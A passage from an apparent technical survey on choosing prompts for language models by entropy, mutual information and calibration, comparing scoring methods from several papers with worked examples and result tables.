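| Prompt A | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Prompt B | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.44 |

Raising confidence from prompt A's level to 0.92 improves log loss only if accuracy is above 0.818. This threshold is high because each wrong answer now adds 2.53 nats of loss, up from 1.61, while the higher confidence reduces the loss on each right answer by only 0.14. Prompt B's accuracy is 0.74, so B correctly scores worse than A on log loss. B's entropy is lower than A's regardless of B's accuracy.

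In this setting, the last column equals the overconfidence gap multiplied by log(c/(1 − c)), which grows without limit as confidence c approaches 1. The same gap therefore produces a much larger difference between log loss and entropy at a confidence of 0.99 than at 0.80.

Log loss is also an imperfect guide to accuracy. If B's accuracy were 0.80, it would be the more accurate prompt by two points but would still have the higher log loss, because it would fall short of 0.818. Veličković and colleagues found that for a model starting at 50% accuracy, many increases in confidence require more than 5 to 10 extra points of accuracy, and that the required accuracy approaches 100% as confidence does. An underconfident model, however, can become more confident and less accurate without its log loss rising. If its confidence is 0.60 and its accuracy is 0.90, log loss stays about the same if confidence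 rises to 0.80 and accuracy drops to 0.76.

They also followed one small model as it trained on parity, which means deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. The model trained on strings of up to 16 digits, and they saved a copy every 100 steps. On new strings of the same lengths, entropy fell as the answers improved, and log loss had a correlation of −0.94 with F1, their measure of accuracy. On strings of 128 digits the correlation was positive, so copies with worse log loss tended to score better. The most accurate copy on these long strings had one of the worst log losses and one of the lowest entropies. Entropy would have been a better guide to that copy than log loss, but they don't report how well it ranked the others. The result mostly shows that a relation between these measures on familiar inputs may not hold on unfamiliar ones.

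### Does the gap stay the same when the wording changes?

The clearest evidence that wording can change the gap between confidence and accuracy comes from an experiment that held the answers fixed. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models a multiple-choice question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The answer appeared as the model's own reply in one version and as part of the user's message in the other. Accuracy was the same in both versions, so any change in average confidence changed the gap. All six models were more confident when the answer appeared as their own. The average increase was 16 points when confidence was the probability of the word "true", 18 points when the model wrote a percentage, and 27 points when it chose from phrases between "very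 low" and "very high". However, the experiment changed how the user asks for confidence, and someone using first-token entropy doesn't ask for it.

Byun and colleagues also varied the answering prompt, comparing more than eight ways of obtaining a confidence estimate. These included asking the model to reason first, warning it of a penalty for mistakes, and asking for several candidate answers. No strategy consistently improved calibration across the models. Asking for reasoning first lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of Qwen3-VL-8B's sampled answers from 0.401 to 0.309 on open-ended questions, but raised InternVL3-2B's from 0.232 to 0.265 on the closed questions of a radiology dataset.

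Without reasoning, Qwen's gap on those questions was 0.400. With reasoning, it was at most the ECE of 0.309, so it shrank by at least nine points. If the two prompts had been equally accurate, the one without reasoning would have looked at least nine points more confident. Differences in accuracy between reasonable prompts are often smaller than that.

*From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) reports a similar pattern when models judge whether one variable directly causes another. No prompt style gave the best calibration across models and datasets. Asking Gemma-4-E4B to reason step by step brought its stated confidence closer to its accuracy on three datasets, as measured by ECE. But it didn't consistently make that confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUROC.

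Plain paraphrases seem to matter less. *I-CALM* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini on a harder version of a standard academic test, with five paraphrased prompts in each subject. The 95% confidence intervals for the ECE of its self-reported confidence overlapped across the paraphrases. ECE varied more between subjects, and was worst in law and engineering. This is the best available support for assuming equal gaps. But overlapping intervals don't rule out small differences in the gap, which could still reverse the order of the paraphrases, since their accuracy may also differ little.

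Two other results offer little reassurance because they test something else. *Look It Up* (2025) used two wordings to ask GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for their confidence on 100 questions, and the two sets of scores had correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. Correlation does not detect a uniform shift. If the second wording had added ten points to every score, the correlation would have been perfect and the gap ten points larger. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) gave stated confidence a stability score of 0.986 when the answering prompt was reworded, and 0.913 when the request for confidence was reworded. The suggested explanation for the higher score is that the answers mostly stayed the same, so the model received almost identical requests to rate them. The higher score is therefore weak evidence about the probabilities behind the answers.

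Confidence in individual answers can change considerably even when the averages don't. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) tested a DeepSeek model and a Claude Sonnet model on trivia questions and found that switching between equivalent prompts moved between 4.0% and 9.1% of answers across a confidence threshold of 0.8.

### Uncertainty over paraphrases

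If confidence depends on wording, the entropy under one prompt leaves out part of the model's uncertainty about the question. The missing part can be written down in the same way as the uncertainty over chains of reasoning. With W for the wording, drawn at random from a set of paraphrases:

H(Y) = H(Y given W) + I(Y;W)

Here H(Y) is the entropy after averaging over the paraphrases, H(Y given W) is the average entropy under a single paraphrase, and I(Y;W) is the part that comes from the wording. Suppose one paraphrase puts 0.9 on Jupiter and 0.1 on Saturn, and another does the reverse. Each has an entropy of 0.33 nats and looks fairly confident. Their average is an even split with an entropy of 0.69 nats, of which 0.37 come from the wording.

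Cox and colleagues tested whether the averaged distribution is a better guide to correctness. They took 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions and had each question paraphrased several ways. With the total number of sampled answers fixed, they compared drawing all the answers from one paraphrase with spreading them over several. GPT-3.5 graded the answers against the answer key. The models tested were GPT-3.5 and the base and chat versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, so the results are dated.

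When GPT-3.5 gave six answers per question, sampling them from six paraphrases instead of one raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.756 to 0.803 on TriviaQA and from 0.602 to 0.620 on Natural Questions. On TriviaQA, six answers from six paraphrases did about as well as twelve answers from one (0.803 and 0.801). But the AUROC of ordinary entropy on Natural Questions stayed at about 0.54.

For Llama 2, they measured uncertainty by converting each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and computing how widely the answers were scattered. With twelve answers per question, the AUROCs were:

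| | One paraphrase, twelve answers | Six paraphrases, two answers each |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, TriviaQA | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Chat model, TriviaQA | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Base model, Natural Questions | 0.778 | 0.779 |
| Chat model, Natural Questions | 0.681 | 0.731 |

Paraphrasing hardly helped the base model, whose uncertainty under a single wording was already informative. It helped the chat model by four to five points, but the chat model still trailed the base model. The chat model's answers also depended more on the wording. On TriviaQA, with two paraphrases and six answers from each, differences between paraphrases accounted for 38% of the variation in the chat model's answers and 34% in the base model's. If wording had no effect, the expected share would be about 17%.

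These figures measure discrimination between questions, so they don't show whether some paraphrases had larger overconfidence gaps than others. They do suggest a risk in choosing the paraphrase with the lowest entropy, because this method uses only the entropy under single wordings and ignores the disagreement between them, which in this study was informative about whether the answer was right.

### What post-training does to calibration

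The difference between the base and chat versions of Llama 2 fits a broader pattern. Developers train a base model to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions and hold conversations. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, to compare six recent open models before and after post-training. The post-trained versions used the chat template, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies.

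| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.245 |

Accuracy rose and calibration got worse in every case. Most of the worsening in calibration came from the training, but the chat template added to it. Applying the template to a model that was already post-trained raised accuracy by 1.1 points on average and ECE by 2.7. Since the template is part of the prompt, this change of prompt made a model more accurate but less well calibrated. The ECEs don't translate directly into overconfidence gaps, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues computed them over the probabilities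 of all four options, not just the top one.

Training on problems with checkable answers has a similar effect. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a reward for each correct solution. On a set of competition problems, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. A version of ECE that counts only overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362, although accuracy improved. They attribute this to the reward, which depends only on whether the solution is correct, so training shifts probability towards whatever earned the reward and does nothing to keep some on the alternatives. It is unclear how they computed the confidence averages, because the paper's formula multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a response, and that product would be close to zero for a long solution.

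Changing the reward can improve calibration. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several schemes on three small models. Rewarding correctness alone produced the most overconfidence. Schemes that included a Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between confidence and outcome, produced well-calibrated models. Ma and colleagues had the model state its confidence after each solution and rewarded the solution and the stated confidence separately. Across five mathematics benchmarks, this reduced Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.435 to 0.128, while accuracy stayed as high as with the ordinary reward. Because the improvement is in the model's stated confidence, it doesn't make the entropy of its answers more reliable.

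Very high confidence also makes it harder to choose between prompts. When every prompt has an average confidence between 0.98 and 1.00, no two can differ in confidence by more than two points. If two prompts have accuracies of 70% and 75%, their gaps between confidence and accuracy must then differ by at least three points. Qwen3-VL-32B is an extreme case, since it gave the same answer almost every time. A second prompt with the same effect would have the same confidence and the same entropy of zero, whatever its accuracy.

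## Should a good prompt lower entropy or raise it?

Researchers have given opposite answers. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, choose prompts for which the model's answers have high average entropy. Sorensen and colleagues compute the same average but prefer prompts that make it low, and Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Adaptive In-Context Learning*, pick the prompt with the lowest entropy on each question. Much of the conflict comes from confusing how uncertain the model is about each question with how varied its answers are over the whole task. If every question has one right answer, a good prompt should make the model sure of each answer without making it give the same answer to every question. If a question has several right answers, or the user wants a realistic spread of answers, low entropy can be a fault.

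### Mutual information

Sorensen and colleagues compute two entropies for each template t over N questions. Conditional entropy is the entropy of the answer distribution on each question, averaged over the questions. Marginal entropy reverses the steps, so that the user averages the answer distributions first and then takes the entropy of the result. Mutual information is the difference:

I(t) = H[(1/N) Σ p(y | x, t)] − (1/N) Σ H[p(y | x, t)]

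The sums run over the questions x, and the template with the highest I(t) is chosen. Mutual information is zero when the model gives the same probabilities for every question. It reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of possible answers, when the model is certain on every question and gives each answer equally often.

The argument for low conditional entropy depends on calibration. Earlier research had found that large networks are well calibrated after about one pass through their training data, but less so after much longer training. Sorensen and colleagues calculated that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had made 1.57 passes on average, so they expected its confident answers to be right more often. This argument is weaker for current chat models because post-training usually makes calibration worse. The argument for high marginal entropy is that a good template shouldn't push the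 model towards one answer regardless of the question.

They also appeal to the data processing inequality, but this theorem doesn't favour any template here. It implies that putting a question into a template can't add to the information the question carries about the answer, and they conclude that the template with the highest mutual information preserves the most. If "the answer" means the model's answer, the question can influence it only through the filled-in template, so the two sides of the inequality are always equal. If it means the correct answer, the score doesn't measure that information, because it uses only the model's probabilities.

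### Global and local entropy

Lu and colleagues studied how the order of solved examples placed before the question in a prompt affects a model's accuracy. Four labelled film reviews can go in 24 orders. On sentiment analysis, some orders gave GPT models more than 85% accuracy and others about 50%. A good order for one model could be useless for another. The accuracy of one order dropped from 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 to 51.6% with the next size down. Under most of the failing orders, the model gave one label far too often.

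Global entropy targets that failure. With s(y) for the share of inputs on which y is the model's top answer:

G(t) = −Σ s(y) log s(y)

Global entropy, G, is zero if the model always answers "positive" and at its maximum if the model uses all the labels equally often. It is similar to marginal entropy, but it counts top answers instead of averaging probabilities, so the two can differ greatly. If the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.51 on every review, marginal entropy is almost at its two-label maximum of 0.693 nats, but global entropy is zero.

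Local entropy is conditional entropy under another name:

L(t) = (1/N) Σ H[p(y | x, t)]

Lu and colleagues prefer prompts for which the average entropy of the model's answers to individual inputs is high. They reason that a model with extreme confidence on every input probably isn't working as it should. At the least it is poorly calibrated, and it may be unable to tell the labels apart. Sorensen and colleagues want the same quantity to be low, as they point out.

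The two groups also measured entropy on different inputs. Sorensen and colleagues used real questions without their labels. Lu and colleagues assumed that the user has no such questions, so they had the model write some. They prompted it with each of the 24 orders, let it continue with a new example in the same format, discarded the example's label because it might be wrong, and pooled the texts. They sampled at a temperature of 2 to get varied output, and some of it is odd.

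### Minimum description length

Wu and colleagues also select and order solved examples, but separately for each question. They start from the minimum description length principle, according to which the best model of some data is the one that allows the shortest encoding of it. A label to which the model gives probability p costs −log p to encode, so the best prompt minimises

−log p(correct label | x, t)

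which is the log loss on that question. Since they don't know the correct label, they average the cost over all the labels, with a weight q(y) for how likely each one is to be correct:

−Σ q(y) log p(y | x, t)

The choice of q determines whether the score favors low or high entropy. Wu and colleagues consider equal weights but reject them because the likely label differs from question to question. Instead, they set q equal to p, the model's own probabilities. The formula then becomes the entropy of the answer distribution, and the best prompt is the one with the lowest entropy.

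Weighting the labels equally would have reversed the preference. With two labels, the expected loss would be 0.69 nats for an even split, 1.20 for 0.9 and 0.1, and 2.31 for 0.99 and 0.01, so the prompt that left the model least confident would look best. Setting q equal to p avoids this by assuming the model is calibrated on the question under every candidate prompt. If the model gives probability 0.9 to the wrong label, the estimated loss is 0.33 nats, but the actual loss is 2.30.

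### How the scores fit together

Yang and colleagues found that each of these scores corresponds roughly to a piece of mutual information.

| Score | Which prompt to choose | Relation to mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | The highest | Marginal entropy minus conditional entropy |
| Global entropy | The highest | First term, with top answers in place of probabilities |
| Local entropy | The highest | Second term, with the sign reversed |
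| Minimum description length | The lowest entropy on each question | Second term, for one question at a time |

Choosing by global entropy or by minimum description length therefore follows half of mutual information, and choosing the highest local entropy works against it.

Mutual information can't guide the choice of a prompt for a single question. As Wu and colleagues note, it is always zero there, because the average over one question is just that question's distribution and the two terms cancel. Yang and colleagues get around this with a hybrid score that takes the first term from the whole task and the second from the question at hand:

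G(t) − H[p(y | x, t)]

### One task and four prompts

Suppose a user has four candidate prompts for sorting film reviews into "positive" and "negative", and half the reviews are of each kind.

- Under prompt P, the model gives "positive" 0.99 on every review.
- Under prompt Q, it gives 0.9 to the right label.
- Under prompt R, it gives 0.9 to the wrong label.
- Under prompt S, it gives 0.55 to "positive" on half the reviews and 0.55 to "negative" on the other half, with no relation to what the reviews say.

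| | P | Q | R | S | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information (highest) | 0 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.005 | Q or R |
| Global entropy (highest) | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | Q, R or S |
| Local entropy (highest) | 0.056 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.688 | S |
| Entropy per question (lowest) | 0.056 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.688 | P on every question |
| Accuracy | 50% | 100% | 0% | 50% | |

Prompt P has the lowest conditional entropy because the model is nearly certain every time. But its answer distribution is the same for every review, so its marginal entropy is also 0.056 and its mutual information, the difference between the two, is zero. Under prompt Q, the average distribution is an even split with an entropy of 0.693, so the mutual information is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. Mutual information therefore excludes both P, where the model ignores the review, and S, where it barely favors either answer.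 The hybrid score also excludes them, with −0.056 for P and 0.005 for S, compared with 0.368 for Q.

None of the scores can distinguish Q from R. Mutual information measures how strongly the answers depend on the reviews, and this dependence is just as strong under R, where the labels are reversed. A user could produce something close to R by mislabelling the solved examples in a prompt. When Wu and colleagues swapped the label words in their examples, so that positive reviews were labelled "negative", accuracy dropped clearly. A subtler case is a prompt that leads the model to sort the reviews by length. If the model calls the long half "positive" with a probability of 0.9 and the short half "negative" with the same probability, mutual information is again 0.368, but accuracy is about 50% if length is unrelated to sentiment. A single labelled review would be enough to tell Q from R, but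 detecting the problem with the length prompt would take more, since its answers are right about half the time.

Whether to raise or lower conditional entropy depends on which bad prompts are among the candidates. Raising it avoids prompts like P, and lowering it avoids prompts like S. Lu and colleagues favored higher entropy and Wu and colleagues favored lower, yet both found that their rule improved the accuracy of the largest GPT-2 on the same collection of film reviews. The most likely explanation is that they applied the rules differently. Lu and colleagues averaged over many invented texts, which reveals when an order makes the model always sure of the same label. Wu and colleagues compared prompts on one real review at a time, where the prompt with the highest entropy is the one that leaves the model most undecided.

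Their figures also suggest that they had few prompts like P. On the film reviews, the average for the lowest-entropy choice out of ten candidates was 0.681, when the maximum for two labels is 0.693 nats. Even the most confident candidates left the model close to undecided. (For two datasets with five and six possible answers, the reported averages are around 5, which is more than an entropy over so few options can be, so it is unclear what the program computed there.)

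Another remedy for prompt P is to correct the probabilities before computing entropy. Yang and colleagues divide the probability of each answer by its average over all the questions under the same prompt, and then rescale. Under P both ratios are 1, so the corrected distribution is an even split with the highest possible entropy, and choosing the prompt with the lowest entropy no longer selects P. After the correction, most of the probability is still on the right label under Q and on the wrong label under R.

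### When one label is much more common

Mutual information and global entropy both favour prompts under which the model uses all the labels equally often. This makes sense only if the correct labels are evenly distributed. Suppose that 90% of the reviews are positive and that, instead of R and S, we use a prompt T under which the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 on half the reviews and "negative" a probability of 0.9 on the other half. Even if the model labels every negative review correctly, it will mislabel 40 of every 100 reviews as negative, so its accuracy can't exceed 60%.

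| | Marginal entropy | Conditional entropy | Mutual information | Global entropy | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0.47 |
| Q | 0.471 | 0.325 | 0.146 | 0.325 | 100% | 1.00 |
| T | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.693 | 60% at best | 0.52 at best |

Both scores rank T above Q, which is wrong by any reasonable measure, since Q is right every time. Mutual information also ranks T above P, although P is 30 points more accurate. Whether this is a mistake depends on the aim. T beats P on macro F1, the measure that Yang and colleagues use, which gives the rare label as much weight as the common one.

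Yang and colleagues expected global entropy to work less well on unbalanced data. But they left out datasets so unbalanced that always giving the most common label would score well, because a prompt like P could look good on them by chance. The most uneven two-label dataset they kept has a 60/40 split, so their tests don't cover a case as extreme as this one. Someone who knows roughly how common each label is could compare the model's average answers with those proportions instead of with an even split. That would favour Q over T here, but it would not distinguish a prompt that labels every review correctly from one that mislabels some but gets the totals right.

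### Inputs that carry no information

High entropy is desirable when the input doesn't favour any answer. Shi, Han and colleagues (2022) tested this with GPT-2 large in *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning*. Their search program, FluentPrompt, finds short strings that improve accuracy when placed in front of a question. One of its better finds for film reviews was 'Kubrick, "The Shining', which raised accuracy from 66.5% to 87.5%. They then replaced the review with "This is a movie review", which doesn't favour either label, and computed the entropy of the model's answer. Among the strings FluentPrompt had found, those that gave higher entropy on this kind of input tended to give higher accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.61 for film reviews, 0.75 for Amazon product reviews and 0.43 for news topics.

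This is because language models tend to favour label words that were common in their training text, whatever the input. A good prompt offsets this bias. Some of the strings that worked well for sentiment classification contained negative words such as "disappointing", which may have countered a preference for "positive".

An invented example shows why the empty input can be more informative than real ones. Under a neutral prompt, the model gives the right label a probability of 0.88 on every review. Under a prompt biased toward "positive", it gives "positive" a probability of 0.99 on positive reviews and 0.73 on negative ones.

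| | Average entropy on real reviews | "Positive" on the empty input | Entropy on the empty input | Accuracy on balanced reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 100% |
| Tilted prompt | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 50% |

The tilted prompt has the lower entropy on real reviews, so someone who wanted low entropy would choose it. The tilt shows up on the empty input. It is consistent to want low entropy on real reviews and high entropy on the empty one, because the model should be sure only when it has evidence.

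This reasoning may also partly explain why choosing prompts with high local entropy works. Some of the texts that Lu and colleagues had the model invent express no clear opinion, so the model should be uncertain about them. Confident answers on such texts would suggest the same lean that Shi and colleagues measured.

The evidence is limited because the correlations come from one small 2019 model and three tasks, and the search program used labelled data to find the strings. Yang and colleagues used empty inputs ("N/A", "[MASK]" and a blank) for a related purpose, correcting the model's answers. The correction lowered performance for more than half of the prompts on 7 of their 13 datasets. They attribute this to the small number of inputs, since a model's answers to one or three odd strings give an unstable estimate of its general bias.

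### When the right answer is a distribution

In some tasks the model's answers are supposed to vary. Some researchers use language models to imitate survey respondents, with one call for each imagined person, and compare the pooled answers with those of a real population. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that the answers vary far too little. They had GPT-4o answer 100 opinion questions with five-point scales from Pew Research Center surveys as 100 different people, described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. When they repeated a sample of these calls 50 times each, 57% of the person-question pairs produced the same answer every time.

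The total variation distance between the simulated responses and the real survey, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares, was 0.46. This means 46% of the simulated responses would have to move to another option to match the survey.

Jang and colleagues then varied the prompt from call to call, choosing at random among four orders of the options, three phrasings of the question and three ways of presenting the person. The distance fell by 21%, to 0.36. On 20 questions they examined more closely, the entropy of the repeated answers rose by 0.42 nats on average, and each extra nat was associated with a 0.27 reduction in the distance. Changing only the spacing, punctuation and opening words raised entropy by 0.003 nats and didn't improve the match.

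When nearly all the answers are the same, almost any added variety helps. If the real shares are 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% and every simulated respondent picks the first option, the distance is 0.60. Choosing among the five options at random would halve it to 0.30 without any knowledge of public opinion. Jang and colleagues checked for this by comparing the simulated Democrats with the simulated Republicans. Noise alone would have blurred the differences between the parties. Instead, the correlation between the simulated differences and those in the Pew data rose from 0.57 to 0.68, and the share of questions on which the simulation got the direction right rose from 64% to 76%. Noise therefore doesn't explain all of the gain.

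The extra entropy came from mixing wordings, so it reflects the part of the model's uncertainty that depends on wording. The experiment supports varying the prompt in such tasks, but it isn't evidence that a single high-entropy prompt would do better than a single low-entropy one. The simulated answers should be about as varied as the real ones, so a prompt can also raise entropy too much.

Asking GPT-4o directly what percentage of the population would choose each option worked better than either method. With one call per question, the distance was 0.22. Asking this way gives the task a right answer again, because the model can reasonably be sure what the percentages are even though they should be spread over the options.

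Post-training seems to cause much of the problem. When GPT-4o was told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A in practically all of 200 calls. Jang and colleagues ran similar tests on OLMo-2, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The average distance from the requested distribution grew from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 after successive stages of post-training. Raising the temperature can't fix the more extreme cases. Where the log-probabilities of the top two options were 14 nats apart, restoring a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, and the interface allows at most 2.

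### Open requests and questions with several correct answers

Post-training has a similar effect on requests that leave the choice to the model. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) gave a post-trained model and its base version eight prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and collected 50 replies to each. For every prompt, the post-trained model's replies covered fewer topics than the base model's, and a larger share of them were on the most common topic.

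They argue that the post-trained model settles on a topic before it writes the first token. To test this, they began the reply themselves with words such as "Haggis is". The post-trained model's entropy over the rest of the reply was higher after "Think of a food" than after "Describe haggis", as one would expect if the opening had overridden a plan. The base model showed the reverse pattern. Any food is an acceptable answer to the open request, so low entropy there does not indicate correctness, and a prompt that raises entropy is better for someone who wants a range of ideas.

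Other experiments by G. and Lindsey suggest that comparing prompts by average token entropy can be misleading. Five models read answers to the same 20 prompts, and each had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. In Llama-3.1-70B, entropy was also lowest when the model both wrote and read the text as its default assistant character, and somewhat higher when a system prompt gave it another persona. A prompt with solved examples written by the model might therefore have lower token entropy than one with examples written by people, just because the text is familiar. Telling the model to act as a scientist might raise token entropy without making its answers worse.

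Factual questions can have several right answers too. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone asking for an over-the-counter headache drug. Of 20 sampled answers, 6 are acetaminophen, 12 are ibuprofen and 2 are wrong. When the question is about the active ingredient in Tylenol, 18 answers are acetaminophen and 2 are wrong. Accuracy is 90% in both cases. If the two wrong answers to each question are the same, the entropy is 0.90 nats for the first question and 0.33 for the second. Adding "such as ibuprofen" to the first question would probably lower its entropy to a similar level, but accuracy might not change.

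To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues built a set of 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six correct answers. They used the same templates throughout, such as "Name one person who received" a certain award between two dates, so that a longer period allows more correct answers. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B, in per cent:

| Correct answers | Accuracy | Confidence from semantic entropy | Agreement between samples |
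|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0 | 60.8 | 51.3 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 57.9 | 48.9 |
| 4 | 59.9 | 49.7 | 40.2 |
| 6 | 61.7 | 45.2 | 35.9 |

Accuracy rises by almost 14 points while both measures of confidence fall by about 15. Grouping answers by meaning doesn't help, because acetaminophen and ibuprofen mean different things. Agreement fell nearly three times as much for the 70-billion-parameter Llama as for the 8-billion-parameter one, apparently because the larger model can give more of the correct answers and alternates between them. This comparison is between different questions, but rewording a single question can have the same effect. A prompt for "an example" allows more correct answers than a prompt for "the best-known example", so its higher entropy isn't a sign of lower accuracy.

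As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose adding up the probabilities of the sampled answers instead of measuring how spread out they are. If the model gives 0.6 to ibuprofen and 0.3 to acetaminophen, the total is 0.9, the same as if it had given 0.9 to one of them. On a mix of questions with different numbers of correct answers, this total separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.767, compared with 0.725 for semantic entropy and 0.753 for agreement. The gain is modest, and the total can mislead, because a model that gives 0.6 to a wrong answer and 0.3 to the right one also gets 0.9. The total works only to the extent that a model spreads its probability over many unlikely guesses when it lacks the information to answer.

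## How well do these scores choose one prompt for a whole task?

On models released between 2019 and 2022, choosing by mutual information usually found a prompt that performed well above the average candidate, and on the largest model it came close to the best one. Global entropy also worked well when the correct labels were evenly distributed. Choosing prompts with high local entropy helped in one set of experiments but did worse than choosing at random in another. Nearly all of this evidence comes from three papers on classification and one-word answers. The few later tests on instruction-tuned models mostly found smaller gains.

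### Mutual information on eight datasets

Sorensen and colleagues wrote 20 templates for each of eight datasets. They made the templates as varied as they could, framing some as exam questions, some as chats between friends and some as Python code. On three datasets, the model had to give a single word, taken from a passage or filling a gap in a text, and any token could be the answer. The other five datasets had two to five permitted answers. The researchers ran every template on 500 inputs per dataset with eight models, from a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to the GPT-3 with 175 billion.

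On the largest model, the template with the highest mutual information beat the average template on all eight datasets and was the best of the 20 on three. Picking at random would find the best template on three or more datasets about 0.6% of the time. On average, this choice closed 90% of the gap between the average template and the best one.

That 90% is an average of shares, so a dataset on which the templates differ by two points counts as much as one on which they differ by twenty. On WiC, where the model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the best accuracy was 54%, and guessing gives 50%. If 20 templates produced independent guesses on 500 questions, the best of them would score about 54% by luck. WiC therefore makes up an eighth of the average even though probably none of its templates was good.

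On COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event, the best accuracy was 78.2%. But without the template that had the highest mutual information, the next choice would have been much less accurate.

On COPA and WiC, the smaller models were near chance and mutual information was a poor guide. On the other six datasets, choosing by mutual information gave an above-average template in 83% of model-dataset combinations, and in all of them for the two largest models. Mutual information and accuracy were correlated at every model size on the three one-word datasets and on a set of commonsense questions with five options. On the two-answer tasks, they were reliably correlated only in larger models, possibly because high mutual information is easier to get by accident when there are only two answers. A model can confidently split film reviews by length, but it can't easily give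 hundreds of different words confidently without using the passages.

Sorensen and colleagues also compared their method with choosing by accuracy on a few labelled questions. They drew between 2 and 256 questions at random, chose one template by mutual information and another by accuracy on those questions, and tested both on the rest, repeating this 100 times for each number. Choosing by mutual information gave the better template on average when there were very few questions, but choosing by accuracy often did better when there were more. With two labelled questions, accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so many of the 20 templates tie, while mutual information can still separate them.

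A template with high mutual information occasionally has low accuracy, so they suggest combining the answers from the top five templates. This did at least as well as combining all 20 on seven of the eight datasets, with a quarter of the computation.

### Ordering solved examples by entropy

Lu and colleagues tested their two entropy scores on eleven text classification datasets, with four sizes of GPT-2 and two of GPT-3. For each of five sets of solved examples, they scored 24 orders of the examples on texts that the model had invented, kept the four orders with the highest entropy, and averaged their accuracy on real questions. The orders chosen by global entropy were 13% more accurate than the average over all orders, and those chosen by local entropy were 9.6% more accurate. These are relative gains, so a rise from 60% to 67.8% would count as 13%.

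The gains depended heavily on the model. Averaging over the eleven datasets gives these accuracies, in per cent:

| Model | All orders | Highest local entropy | Highest global entropy | Best four orders | Share of gap closed by global entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.8 billion | 57.5 | 63.7 | 67.0 | 72.2 | 65% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 61.8 | 67.8 | 69.4 | 74.6 | 59% |
| GPT-3, 2.7 billion | 62.0 | 64.7 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 40% |
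| GPT-3, 175 billion | 80.6 | 81.2 | 81.7 | 84.2 | 29% |

The trend is the opposite of the one for mutual information, which worked best on the largest model. Part of the reason is that example order affected the largest GPT-3 less, so there was less to gain. But the share of the gap that global entropy closed also fell. The last row is the least certain, because Lu and colleagues could afford only two sets of examples and 12 orders on that model. Most of that model's gain from global entropy came from two datasets. Accuracy rose from 71.2% to 76.3% on telling subjective sentences from objective ones, and from 75.1% to 79.9% on CB, a small set of questions about whether one statement follows from another. On five-way film ratings, accuracy fell from 54.4% to 53.2%.

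They also tried holding back two of the four solved examples as a tiny labelled test set. On film reviews with the largest GPT-2, this raised accuracy from 66.8% to 71.4%, while local entropy raised it to 76.7% and global entropy to 81.8%. Mutual information also did better than two labelled examples.

### All the scores on the same prompts

These two papers used different tasks, prompts and models, so we can't tell from their figures which score is better. Yang and colleagues compared the scores directly on 13 datasets, using 100 prompts per dataset and ten models with 1.3 to 66 billion parameters. GPT-3.5 wrote most of the prompts, and two of the researchers corrected them. In the main experiments, the prompts contained no solved examples, and the scores were calculated on real questions instead of invented ones. The detailed results are for OPT 2.7B, which Meta released in 2022. The other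 nine models showed much the same pattern.

No score was best on every dataset. Global entropy and the lowest entropy on each question did best on datasets with balanced labels, with mutual information close behind. Mutual information did best when the labels were unbalanced, as one would expect, since it favors equal use of the labels less strongly.

Mutual information fell behind on four datasets whose options are whole sentences that change from question to question. Yang and colleagues traced this to the original method's use of only the first token of each answer. To test this, they gave the classification tasks new label names of one or two tokens. Using every token then led to better prompts in all but one comparison.

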